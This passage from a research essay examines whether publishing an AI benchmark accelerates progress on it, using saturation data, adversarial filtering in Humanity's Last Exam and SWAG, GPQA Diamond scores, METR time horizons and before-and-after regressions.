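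The method can't correct for a badly chosen list of benchmarks, though. It would work best on a list fixed when the benchmarks were released, such as every benchmark in a conference's proceedings. It also assumes that someone is still testing systems on the unsaturated benchmarks. If developers stop using one, it may look unsaturated for decades, even if current systems could saturate it.

The 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied are better evidence on this question than a list of well-known saturated benchmarks, because they include benchmarks that have not saturated. Among those over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, only somewhat more than the 42.9% among those under two. If every benchmark had the same fixed chance of saturating each month, the younger group's share would imply that at least 75% of the older group should be saturated by now (1 − 0.571^2.5).

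The shortfall would appear if newer benchmarks saturate faster than older ones did at the same age. But it could also appear without any change over time, if easy benchmarks saturate early and hard ones last for years. The sample could also be missing older benchmarks that saturated and that developers stopped reporting before 2022. The data slightly favor shorter lifespans but are far from conclusive.

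### Faster progress in general

If benchmarks now last less long, the reason may be that AI as a whole is improving faster, rather than that releasing a benchmark speeds progress. A benchmark's lifespan is roughly the amount systems have to improve divided by how fast they improve, so doubling the rate of improvement halves the lifespan even if everyone ignores the benchmark.

There is good evidence that AI progress sped up around 2024. Epoch AI tested for this using its Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale using the method from Ho and colleagues, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Two connected straight lines fitted those records better than a single line. The best fit put the break at April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 index points a year to 15.5.

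That is a 1.85-fold speed-up, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.1. At the central estimate, a benchmark that would have lasted three years at the old pace lasts about 19 months at the new one. This could explain a large drop in lifespans since 2024, but not why GLUE lasted only a year after its 2018 release.

Epoch AI also found that progress on METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% from October 2024. That figure is sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR updated its tasks and testing software in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The change in measurement alone raised the measured pace by about a quarter. METR reports that the doubling time over the whole period since GPT-2 stayed at 196 days.

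Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a more thorough test, comparing eight curves, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. On the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the speed-up is more certain than its exact shape or date.

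The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such limits. The result is tentative because the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared.

This matters for the question of releases because the three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which companies have deliberately targeted and where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI also calculates its index from scores on 39 benchmarks, so if releasing benchmarks raises scores generally, some of that increase will appear in the index as general progress. The rival explanation is therefore less independent of benchmarks than it looks. Still, the speed-up matches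 the arrival of reasoning models more closely than it matches any single benchmark release.

### What lifespans can reveal about releases

Even if benchmarks were proven to last less long than they used to, that would be poor evidence that releasing a benchmark speeds progress, because the comparison is between newer and older benchmarks, not between progress with and without a release.

Even if releases had no effect, benchmark lifespans would have shrunk when general progress sped up in 2024. Lifespans could also have held steady despite a large effect. If every release in the past 20 years had doubled the pace of progress on its own benchmark, lifespans would have been half as long throughout, with no decline. A decline would be evidence about releases only if it were larger than faster progress and easier starting points could explain. Even then, it would suggest that the effect of releases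 had grown, but it wouldn't show how large the effect is. To measure that, researchers need to know how fast systems were improving at the same tasks before the benchmark came out.

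## How the choice of hard tasks makes progress look faster after release

Benchmark designers usually pick tasks that current systems fail. This difficulty selection can make progress look faster after a benchmark's release even if the release changed nothing. A before-and-after comparison can therefore mislead even researchers who know how fast systems were improving before the release.

### A surge with no change in pace

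Suppose the log-odds of the best score rise by 2 a year before and after release. The table shows two benchmarks, one released when the best score is 5% and the other when it is 50%.

| Years since release | Released at 5% | Log-odds | Released at 50% | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7% | −4.9 | 12% | −2 |
| 0 | 5% | −2.9 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | −0.9 | 88% | 2 |
| 2 | 74% | 1.1 | 98% | 4 |
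| 3 | 96% | 3.1 | 99.8% | 6 |

On the harder benchmark, the best score rises by about 4 points in the year before release, then by 23 and 46 points in the next two years. Plotted as percentages, progress appears to speed up sharply at release. On the easier benchmark, the best score rises by 38 points in both the year before release and the year after. In log-odds, both benchmarks' scores follow straight lines. A benchmark released when the best score was 80% would show a slowdown, from a gain of 45 points in the year before release to 17 in the year after.

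Few designers would release a benchmark on which models already score 80%, though. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) calls such a benchmark already dead because it leaves so little room for improvement. The early scores in the previous section were 12% on OSWorld and 2% on FrontierMath, so most well-known recent benchmarks start where the curve is about to steepen.

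### Questions kept because a model got them wrong

Many designers also test each candidate question on particular models and keep it only if the models fail, which is called adversarial filtering. The models get some of those questions wrong through bad luck, so the filter pushes their scores down, and using log-odds doesn't correct this.

Suppose designers write 1,000 questions. A model always gets 500 of them wrong and gets each of the others right half the time, so its true score is 25%. The designers ask it every question once and keep the 750 it gets wrong. Its score on those questions starts at 0%, but if they run the same model again, it will get about 125 of them right, or 17%. A result picked for being unusually bad tends to be followed by a better one, an effect called regression to the mean.

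Now suppose a second model is exactly as good as the first, but the questions it finds impossible are unrelated to those the first finds impossible. It will score about 25%. If it comes out after the benchmark, recorded scores will rise from 17% to 25% with no improvement in ability.

A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model can't answer a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on questions that people find easy. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants.

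In 2018, Rowan Zellers and colleagues used filtering to build SWAG, a language test in which a system picks the most plausible of four endings to a description of an everyday scene. A program generated wrong endings, and the researchers kept replacing those that simple classifiers could spot. The best system they tested scored 59%, compared with 88% for people. About two months later, Google's language model BERT scored 86%. BERT was a real advance that did well on many other tests, but the researchers had filtered the endings with weaker models, so they could not remove clues that only a model like BERT could find.

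The same group then built HellaSwag with BERT in the filter. BERT scored 47% on it, while people scored above 95%. Some of the questions came from different material, but the choice of filter probably explains much of BERT's fall from 86% on SWAG. By April 2020, the best score on HellaSwag was about 86%.

For Adversarial NLI, Yixin Nie and colleagues had people do the filtering by writing sentences until a model misjudged whether one followed from a given passage. BERT scored 0% on the first round's test questions because they were chosen for having fooled it. Later rounds used a group of models and picked one at random for each attempt, yet the group still scored below the 33% expected from guessing. People had evidently found weaknesses that the models shared. These questions also stayed hard for longer. In 2020, the much larger GPT-3 scored only about 40% on the third round, so scores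 on a filtered test don't always rise quickly after release.

### The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented recent case is the expert-level exam that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, released in January 2025. They collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best 550. Each question went through these steps:

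1. The contributor submitted a question, an answer and a detailed solution.
2. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) attempted it. If it was text-only, o1-mini and o1-preview tried it too.
3. A question with an exact short answer passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.
4. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees gave feedback, and the contributor revised the question.
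5. Organizers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would fail, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. The public exam has 2,500 questions, and the organizers keep others private to check for overfitting. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by altering the number of answer choices. Contributors were therefore looking for weaknesses in these particular models, which probably strengthened the filter.

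Phan and colleagues then ran eight models on the finished exam. The table gives their scores on the text-only questions, which all eight could attempt.

| Model | Used in the filter | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | Yes | 6.6% |
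| o1 | Yes | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | No | Yes | 13.4% |

About three quarters of the questions require an exact answer, and every model used to filter questions had failed all of those at submission. These models' scores of 2% to 8% on the rerun therefore came mostly from regression to the mean. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

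Scores then climbed quickly. *ReThinker* (2026) gives about 25.4% for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The *Humanity's Last Exam* page on There's AI For That, which lists developers' own results, has Grok 4 Heavy, a version that uses more computation, at 44.4% the same month. It also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.4% in February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 46.9% and Kimi K2.6 at 54.0% in April. Both April scores are above the 44.7% that Lee gives as the best that month, probably because developers test under different conditions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, replaced the exam in its index with a refined 1,000-question version, so the new results don't continue the old series.

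### How much of the first rise the filter could explain

A rough estimate comes from comparing o1, which was in the filter, with similar models that were not. One candidate is DeepSeek-R1, which was 5 points behind o1 on Chatbot Arena in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI, when both models were rated about 1,400. Another is o3-mini at high effort, which Ho and colleagues place level with o1 on their capability scale, at 2.29 and 2.28.

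DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 by 0.09 log-odds on the exam's text questions, and o3-mini beat it by 0.60. The rise from o1 to Grok 4 was about 1.39. If the filter caused these gaps entirely, it would explain between 7% and 43% of that rise, or between 4% and 27% of the rise from o1 to Grok 4 Heavy.

The upper figures are probably too high. Most of o3-mini's lead came from mathematics, where it scored 18.6% to o1's 7.4%, and from physics, where it scored 15.3% to 6.9%. Of the other six subject groups, it led in two, trailed in three and tied in one. The filter applied to every subject, so a large penalty for o1 should have appeared in more of them. But o3-mini may have less knowledge outside mathematics and science, which would hide some of the penalty.

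However, neither comparison accounts for weaknesses that the whole generation of models shared. If the filter selected questions that every model of late 2024 tended to get wrong for the same reason, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini would also have had starting scores that were too low. A later model could then gain many points by overcoming a few common weaknesses, which would be real progress but narrower than the scores suggest. So the filter probably explains a modest part of the first rise, though these comparisons can't set a firm upper limit on its share.

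### Wrong answers that pass the filter

A filter of this kind also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers. Nearly all of those 2,100 would pass, making up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed. Human reviewers might not have caught them, because the organizers didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

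In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. After two rounds of auditing samples of 200 questions, they estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set.

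A disputed answer may still be correct, since some answers rest on a contributor's own experiments or on an obscure paper that a reviewer might not know. But if all the disputed answers were wrong, the exam's ceiling would be about 85%, and a score of 47% would be more than halfway there. Errors in the answer key have little effect on the first rise, when scores were far below the ceiling, but they could make later progress look slower than it was.

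### Benchmarks that arrive when a problem looks ripe

Designers also choose when to build a benchmark. A coding test isn't much use while every system writes gibberish, but it becomes attractive once systems produce programs that nearly work. Funders and contributors are easier to find by then. If the same early successes have led companies to invest in coding, progress may speed up just as the benchmark comes out, even if nobody at those companies looks at it.

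The release and the speed-up have a common cause. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't correct for this, because the background trend really does get steeper.

Humanity's Last Exam may be an example. All four reasoning models in the table above scored higher than any of the other four. OpenAI had released o1 before the exam came out, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini appeared in the same month as the exam. So the method behind these reasoning models, which was also behind much of the next year's progress, was already in use and raising scores on these questions. The exam could still have sped up progress, but a steep rise in 2025 was likely even without it.

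### The dispute over capability indices

Lewis (August 2026) argues in the essay *General capability* that indices built from many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, have the same problem. If benchmark designers keep choosing tests that separate current models, the index depends on their choices as well as on the models.

The index formula allows for differences in difficulty and steepness, so a steep new benchmark shouldn't by itself make progress look faster. But Lewis points out that the formula can separate steeper benchmarks from faster progress only by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, once shifted and stretched. The curves for chess puzzles and science questions may have different shapes. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but can't show whether one gap in capability is twice as large as another, and a claim that progress has accelerated depends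 on the size of those gaps.

Lewis applies this to the acceleration of 2024, which was the main rival explanation for shorter benchmark lifespans. Reasoning models arrived at about that time, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that shrinks the estimates. Adding many reasoning tests may have weighted the index toward what the new models did best.

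METR's time horizons also began growing faster, but Lewis suspects that they share the index's flaw, which would make them weaker corroboration. The speed-up begins at about the point where models finish METR's set of very short software actions and start making headway on its set of longer projects. Steady progress on individual steps can look like a sudden acceleration on longer tasks, because small improvements compound. If a project takes 20 steps and every step must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate for the project from 12% to 36%.

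The coding benchmark WeirdML showed no acceleration. That result fits this account, because WeirdML is a single test with a fairly shallow curve, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, that companies hadn't focused their training on such tasks.

There are several objections to Lewis's argument, some of which Lewis raises. The newer benchmarks might really be steeper, in which case the formula would handle them correctly. Very easy and very hard benchmarks could also look shallow only because most of the models tested on them score near the top or bottom. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad trend, but the straight line still gives every benchmark the same shape.

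Ho and colleagues' method also uses no information about dates, yet it produces a fairly straight trend over time and predicts METR's time horizons well (R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). That is good evidence that the index tracks something real. It is weaker evidence about a bend in 2024, because two measures that both moved toward harder reasoning tasks could bend together. Ho and colleagues also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet, which makes the most recent part of the scale the least certain.

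Lewis's explanation is plausible but unproven. One could test it directly by scoring each model only on benchmarks released before it and seeing whether the acceleration remains. Lewis didn't refit the index on only the earlier or only the later benchmarks, because the data are already sparse and using fewer benchmarks would add noise that could hide a real acceleration.

Some index publishers openly select for difficulty. When Artificial Analysis updated its index in October 2026, it removed saturated questions from one test and adopted a hard 40-question subset of another. The leading model scored 58 on the new version. Such updates keep the index useful for comparing current models, but each one moves the best score back toward the steep part of the curve, where scores rise fastest. On the same day, the company launched a separate index to track capability over time.

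### Correcting for difficulty selection

Converting the scores to log-odds removes the surge in the first example, provided that the S-shaped curve is about right. Researchers can then test whether the line becomes steeper at the release date. If the highest possible score is known, they should divide each score by it before converting, since a score of 80% is close to the maximum when the maximum is 85%.

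When a benchmark has been adversarially filtered, the comparison should exclude the filter models and any close relatives likely to make the same mistakes. For Humanity's Last Exam, excluding the filter models leaves only four of the eight models tested at release, and one of those four, o3-mini, is arguably a close relative of o1, a filter model. Excluding models also doesn't correct for weaknesses that the remaining models share with the filter models. Designers could do better by setting aside a random sample of questions before filtering and having experts check them in the same way as the filtered ones. If scores on the filtered questions then rose faster in log-odds than scores on this sample, the filter would be a likely reason.

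Another approach is to use exams written for people, because their difficulty never depended on which tasks AI systems fail. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems for talented school students every year, on dates that don't depend on AI progress. According to Stanford HAI, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Stanford HAI also reports that AI has reached or approached the human level on the AIME, an American school competition.

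Human exams also have limits. Each Olympiad problem is worth seven points, so the whole improvement from 2024 to 2025 was equivalent to one problem, and one year's problems can be harder than another's. People also choose which exams to report. The Olympiad attracted far more attention once AI systems were close to winning medals, so the choice of exam can bring back the timing problem even when the choice of questions doesn't cause it. Past papers are also widely available for training.

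*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests tracking specific milestones instead of reducing them to one number. Milestones avoid the distortions of percentages, but one chosen because systems are about to reach it has the same timing problem.

### Tests that every system fails

El Filali and Bedar recommend that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at release. They report that Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, goes further and suggests writing questions so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times better. This is sensible advice for making a benchmark last, but following it makes the effect of a release much harder to measure.

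At the steady pace of 2 log-odds a year, scores on a benchmark would rise from 0.1% at release to 0.7% after one year, 5% after two, 29% after three and 75% after four. A researcher who looked only at the first year would conclude that the release had done nothing, while one who looked at the fourth might credit the 46-point jump to the benchmark's growing popularity.

Running older models on the benchmark also couldn't show whether they had been improving quickly, slowly or not at all before its release. Most would score zero, and the log-odds of zero are undefined. For models that scored just above zero, one lucky guess could noticeably change the estimated pace, because a score of 0.7% on a 500-question test means three or four correct answers.

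To measure whether releasing a benchmark speeds progress, designers would need to include easier questions that older systems can sometimes answer, even if the best models soon score about the same on them. They could report scores on the hard questions separately for anyone comparing the latest systems.

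## Comparing progress before and after a release

Researchers can find out how fast AI was improving before a benchmark existed by running older systems on it, a method called retroactive scoring. If the best score climbs faster after the release than before, the release may have sped up progress. This is the most direct test for a single benchmark, and it needs only scores and dates, but there are rarely enough scores to conclude much.

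### The procedure

1. Choose the release date before looking at the scores. It could be the date of the preprint, the date the questions went online, or the date a developer first reported a score. The preprint is usually the first chance outsiders have to respond. The first developer report is the riskiest choice, because companies may start reporting a benchmark once they do well on it.
2. Run older systems on the benchmark with the same prompts, tools and scoring as newer ones, and keep those that beat every system released before them. Leave out any models that the designers used to filter the questions, since their scores start too low.
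3. Rescale the scores so that guessing counts as 0% and the ceiling as 100%, then convert them to log-odds. Epoch AI rescales scores this way for its capability index. It found an error rate of 43% in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, so a raw score of 25% there becomes 44%.
4. Drop scores near the floor and ceiling, for example below 5% or above 95% after rescaling. On a 200-question test, going from one right answer to two adds 0.70 log-odds, while going from 100 to 101 adds only 0.02. A lucky guess at the bottom can therefore outweigh a real improvement in the middle.
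5. Fit this equation to the remaining scores:

log-odds = a + b·t + d·A + c·A·t

Here t is the time in years since the release, which is negative for systems that came before it, and A is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The coefficient b is the slope of the trend before the release, and a is the level that trend reaches on the release date.

The coefficient d measures a sudden jump in scores at release. Such a jump suggests a one-off adaptation, such as learning the benchmark's answer format. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI gives no credit for answers that aren't in the required format, so some models score below the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who fixed the formatting would raise the model's score at once without teaching it any science, but the fix would produce no further gains.

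The coefficient c is the change in slope, and a positive value suggests a lasting acceleration. The estimated effect t years after the release is d + c·t, so a small c can eventually contribute more to the effect than a large d.

A one-off jump and a steeper slope are harder to separate in practice. If four companies each gain a one-off jump from adapting to the format, but do so two, five, eight and eleven months after the release, the best score could climb in small steps all year, and the regression would show a steeper slope.

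### An invented example

The eight systems below are invented. Each set a record on a benchmark when it came out, and the scores are already rescaled.

| Years since release | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 9% | −2.30 |
| −0.75 | 10% | −2.20 |
| −0.50 | 15% | −1.70 |
| −0.25 | 31% | −0.80 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 88% | 1.95 |
| 1.00 | 90% | 2.20 |

The regression gives a slope of 2.0 log-odds a year before the release and 2.6 after it, so c is 0.6. The jump d is 0.2. Taken at face value, the release sped up progress by 30%, and a year later the best score was about 91%, when it would have been 82% without the release.

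But the scores scatter around the fitted lines, typically by about 0.3 log-odds. With eight points and four coefficients, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from −1.5 to 2.7, so the release could have more than doubled the pace of progress or cut it by three quarters. The interval for d runs from −1.2 to 1.6. Without the release, the score after a year could have been anywhere from roughly 26% to 98%. This range is wide because the estimate extends a line fitted to nine months of data by more than a year.

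More systems would help, but with the same scatter, researchers would need nearly 50 record-setting systems on each side of the release, spread over a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.6. A longer period would reduce that number, but at 2 log-odds a year the best score goes from 5% to 95% in just under three years. That leaves about a year and a half on each side, which would still require about 20 systems per side.

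Real data can be just as noisy. *EconEvals* (2025), which tests how well AI agents make economic decisions, regressed scores on release dates for eight models. Scores on the basic scheduling tasks rose by 27 points a year with a standard error of 12, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 50 points a year. That uncertainty is for one slope fitted to all eight models, and a before-and-after comparison has to estimate two slopes.

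### Why the comparison can fail

Each developer supplies few data points. Dave and colleagues used Epoch AI's archive to calculate how often eight leading companies raised their own best score on a benchmark. The median gaps were mostly between 2.6 and 4.75 months, so a company typically adds two to five points a year. Many of those points don't beat the industry's best score. Including weaker systems would give more points, but small and cheap models follow a different trend from the leading ones. If their share of the sample changed after the release, the slope could change too.

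Old models can also become unavailable or hard to retest. When METR revised its time-horizon tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some had been too far from the frontier to matter for the trend. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

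Even when an old model is still available, testing it with prompts and tools designed for newer models can lower its score and make progress look faster than it was. METR compared its old and new testing software on the same tasks. With the new software, the estimated time horizon of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell by about 35%, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, fell by only about 7%, from 289 minutes to 270. As a result, the doubling time calculated from those two models fell from about 113 days to about 102, although neither model had changed. Much of this could be random variation between runs, but METR found that GPT-4o did score better on the tasks with the old software.

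The release date can also be the wrong dividing line for developers who had access to the benchmark earlier. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, so any effect on OpenAI could have begun before the public release. Progress before the release would then be faster, and the comparison would understate the benchmark's effect.

The opposite problem is that a benchmark takes time to affect new models, because developers collect training data and design training tasks months before a model comes out. Claude 2.1 is dated 21 November 2023, the day after the GPQA preprint, so the regression would count it as "after" although the benchmark can't have influenced it. Researchers could leave out every system from the first six months after release, but in the invented example that would remove two of the four later systems. A straight line always fits two points perfectly,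 so researchers couldn't estimate how much the later systems scatter around their trend.

Finally, the method attributes any change around the release date to the release, even if it has another cause. The general acceleration since 2024 makes this a serious problem. Based on estimates by Ho and colleagues, that acceleration would add about 1.3 log-odds a year to the slope on a benchmark with a steepness of 4, more than twice the change in the invented example. Separating it from a release effect requires comparison benchmarks.

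### What the GPQA Diamond scores show

No published study appears to have fitted this regression at a benchmark's release date. The closest is Epoch AI's 2026 report on acceleration, which allowed for a jump and a change in slope when reasoning models arrived. Two of its checks could also be useful in a study of releases. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores interpolated for every day between records, because a burst of model launches can look like faster progress. It also dropped observations one at a time to see whether this changed which curve fit best.

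The data for a rough comparison are public. Epoch AI runs both older and recent models and logs every answer (*A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub*, 2025). Its results for GPQA Diamond include six systems dated between June and early November 2023, before the benchmark came out. Three of them set records. The table shows these and the main later records, with log-odds calculated with and without the correction for guessing.

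| System | Date | Score | Log-odds, corrected | Log-odds, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31% | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35% | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 (before release) | 42% | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 54% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 62% | 0.0 | 0.5 |
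| o1 | December 2024 | 77% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 80% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 84% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% | 1.6 | 1.9 |

With the correction, the log-odds rose by about 3.0 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo and by about 1.8 a year from Claude 3 Opus to Grok 4, so progress seems to have slowed after the release. Without the correction, the rates are 1.2 and 1.5, so progress seems to have sped up.

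The corrected figures are better in principle, but they depend heavily on GPT-4's score, which was only six points above guessing. GPT-4 scored higher, at 38.8%, in the paper that introduced GPQA, probably because of differences in prompting. Using that score would cut the corrected rate before the release from 3.0 to about 0.7, turning the slowdown into a large acceleration. Dropping GPT-4 for being too close to guessing would leave only two records from before the release, covering four months.

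So these scores can't show even whether the slope rose or fell. Testing even older models wouldn't help much, because GPT-3.5 Turbo (28%) and Llama 2-70B (26%) already scored barely above guessing. Newer models can't add much either, because Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and at scores that high a few disputed answers could determine the slope.

The timing of the gains is a little more informative, because the fastest gains came with the first reasoning models, most of a year after the release. The corrected log-odds rose at about 1.2 a year between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covers the first seven months after the release, and then at about 2.6 a year until o1 came out in December 2024. Reasoning models are the simpler explanation because they raised scores in many subjects, though a delayed effect of the release could produce the same pattern.

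Combining scores from different sources is reasonable, at least for newer models. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs for leading models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most agreed closely. GPT-4's two scores show that the same can't be assumed for every older model.

FrontierMath, released in November 2024, provides even less evidence. The earlier systems in Epoch AI's data all scored between 0% and 2%, too close to zero to show a trend. There is therefore no earlier rate of progress to compare with the apparent jump after release, when scores reached 9% with o1 in December 2024 and 25% with GPT-5 in August 2025.

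### METR's attempt to measure the past

METR's series of time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, shows how much more retroactive scoring can recover when researchers plan for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes early exploratory work that measured nine models, two from 2023 and the rest from 2024, on tasks that mostly took people from a minute to many hours. The trend was very uncertain. Using only the 2024 models gave a time horizon that doubled about every three months, compared with about every six for a longer set of models.

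Older models couldn't fill the gap, because GPT-3 scored 0% on the main set of longer tasks and GPT-3.5 scored 1%. So Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 very short tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. On these tasks, GPT-2 scored 40%, GPT-3 scored 65% and GPT-3.5 scored 95%.

The short tasks were written before anyone working on them had seen how AI systems did, and a task was removed only if more than one human tester failed it. This avoids the selection for difficulty that affects many other benchmarks. With the short tasks included, Kwa and colleagues could estimate a trend from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). They also took the trend for newer models on the longer tasks alone and extended it backwards. Its doubling time was 172 days, within the margin of error of the full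 trend.

The early part of the series still relies on substitute models and an assumed score. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested models that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted them at the original release dates. GPT-2 couldn't take in enough text to attempt the longer tasks, so they gave it zero on those. That seems safe, since the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero.

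A harder problem is that old and new models succeed on almost entirely different tasks. GPT-4 scored 98% on the short tasks, so those can't distinguish it from later models, while GPT-3 fails the long ones. The two sets can be compared only by how long the tasks take humans, and the same proportional increase in human time doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a constant relationship between the two. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

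This affects before-and-after comparisons because leading models passed through that easy range in 2023 and 2024. A benchmark released as they entered the range would seem to have sped up progress, and one released as they left would seem to have slowed it. Researchers could avoid this error by comparing slopes measured on Fithian's difficulty scale instead of in minutes.

METR's figures also allow a crude comparison of progress before and after it published its own tasks in March 2025. In its January 2026 estimates, the horizon grew from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 117 days. It then reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every 113 days, which is almost the same rate. But if the comparison starts from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which had nearly the same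 horizon as the later one, the earlier doubling time becomes 174 days and progress appears to speed up after publication. METR also keeps most of its tasks private, so even a reliable finding of no change would be weak evidence about fully public benchmarks.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported fixing a modelling mistake, which changed these numbers again. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost nothing, the doubling time after publication would rise from 113 days to about 130. The test setup also varies between models. METR's staff try each new model on a set of practice tasks and then choose suitable tool software for it, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

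The long-run slope is less sensitive to errors in human completion times than the individual horizon estimates are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in those times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that makes every task look twice as long, for example, doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the slope. This is encouraging for before-and-after comparisons, which depend on slopes. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that with the public data.

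METR published its latest revision in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had warned in May that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it needed new ones. The longer tasks should make the recent end of the trend more precise, but not the earlier part, because a model with a horizon of a few minutes will fail nearly all of them.

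## Using comparison benchmarks to estimate the effect of release

To separate the effect of releasing a benchmark from changes that would have happened anyway, researchers can compare how progress changed on that benchmark with how it changed over the same period on similar, unreleased tests. Economists call this method difference-in-differences and often use it to study policies. For example, if the share of people with health insurance rises by 8 percentage points in US states that expand Medicaid, a public insurance programme, and by 3 points in states that don't, the estimated effect of the expansion is 5 points.

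In the invented example from the previous section, progress on the released benchmark went from 2.0 log-odds a year to 2.6. Now suppose the researchers also have a set of matched tests that stayed unreleased:

| | Slope before | Slope after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Unreleased tests | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference | | | 0.1 |

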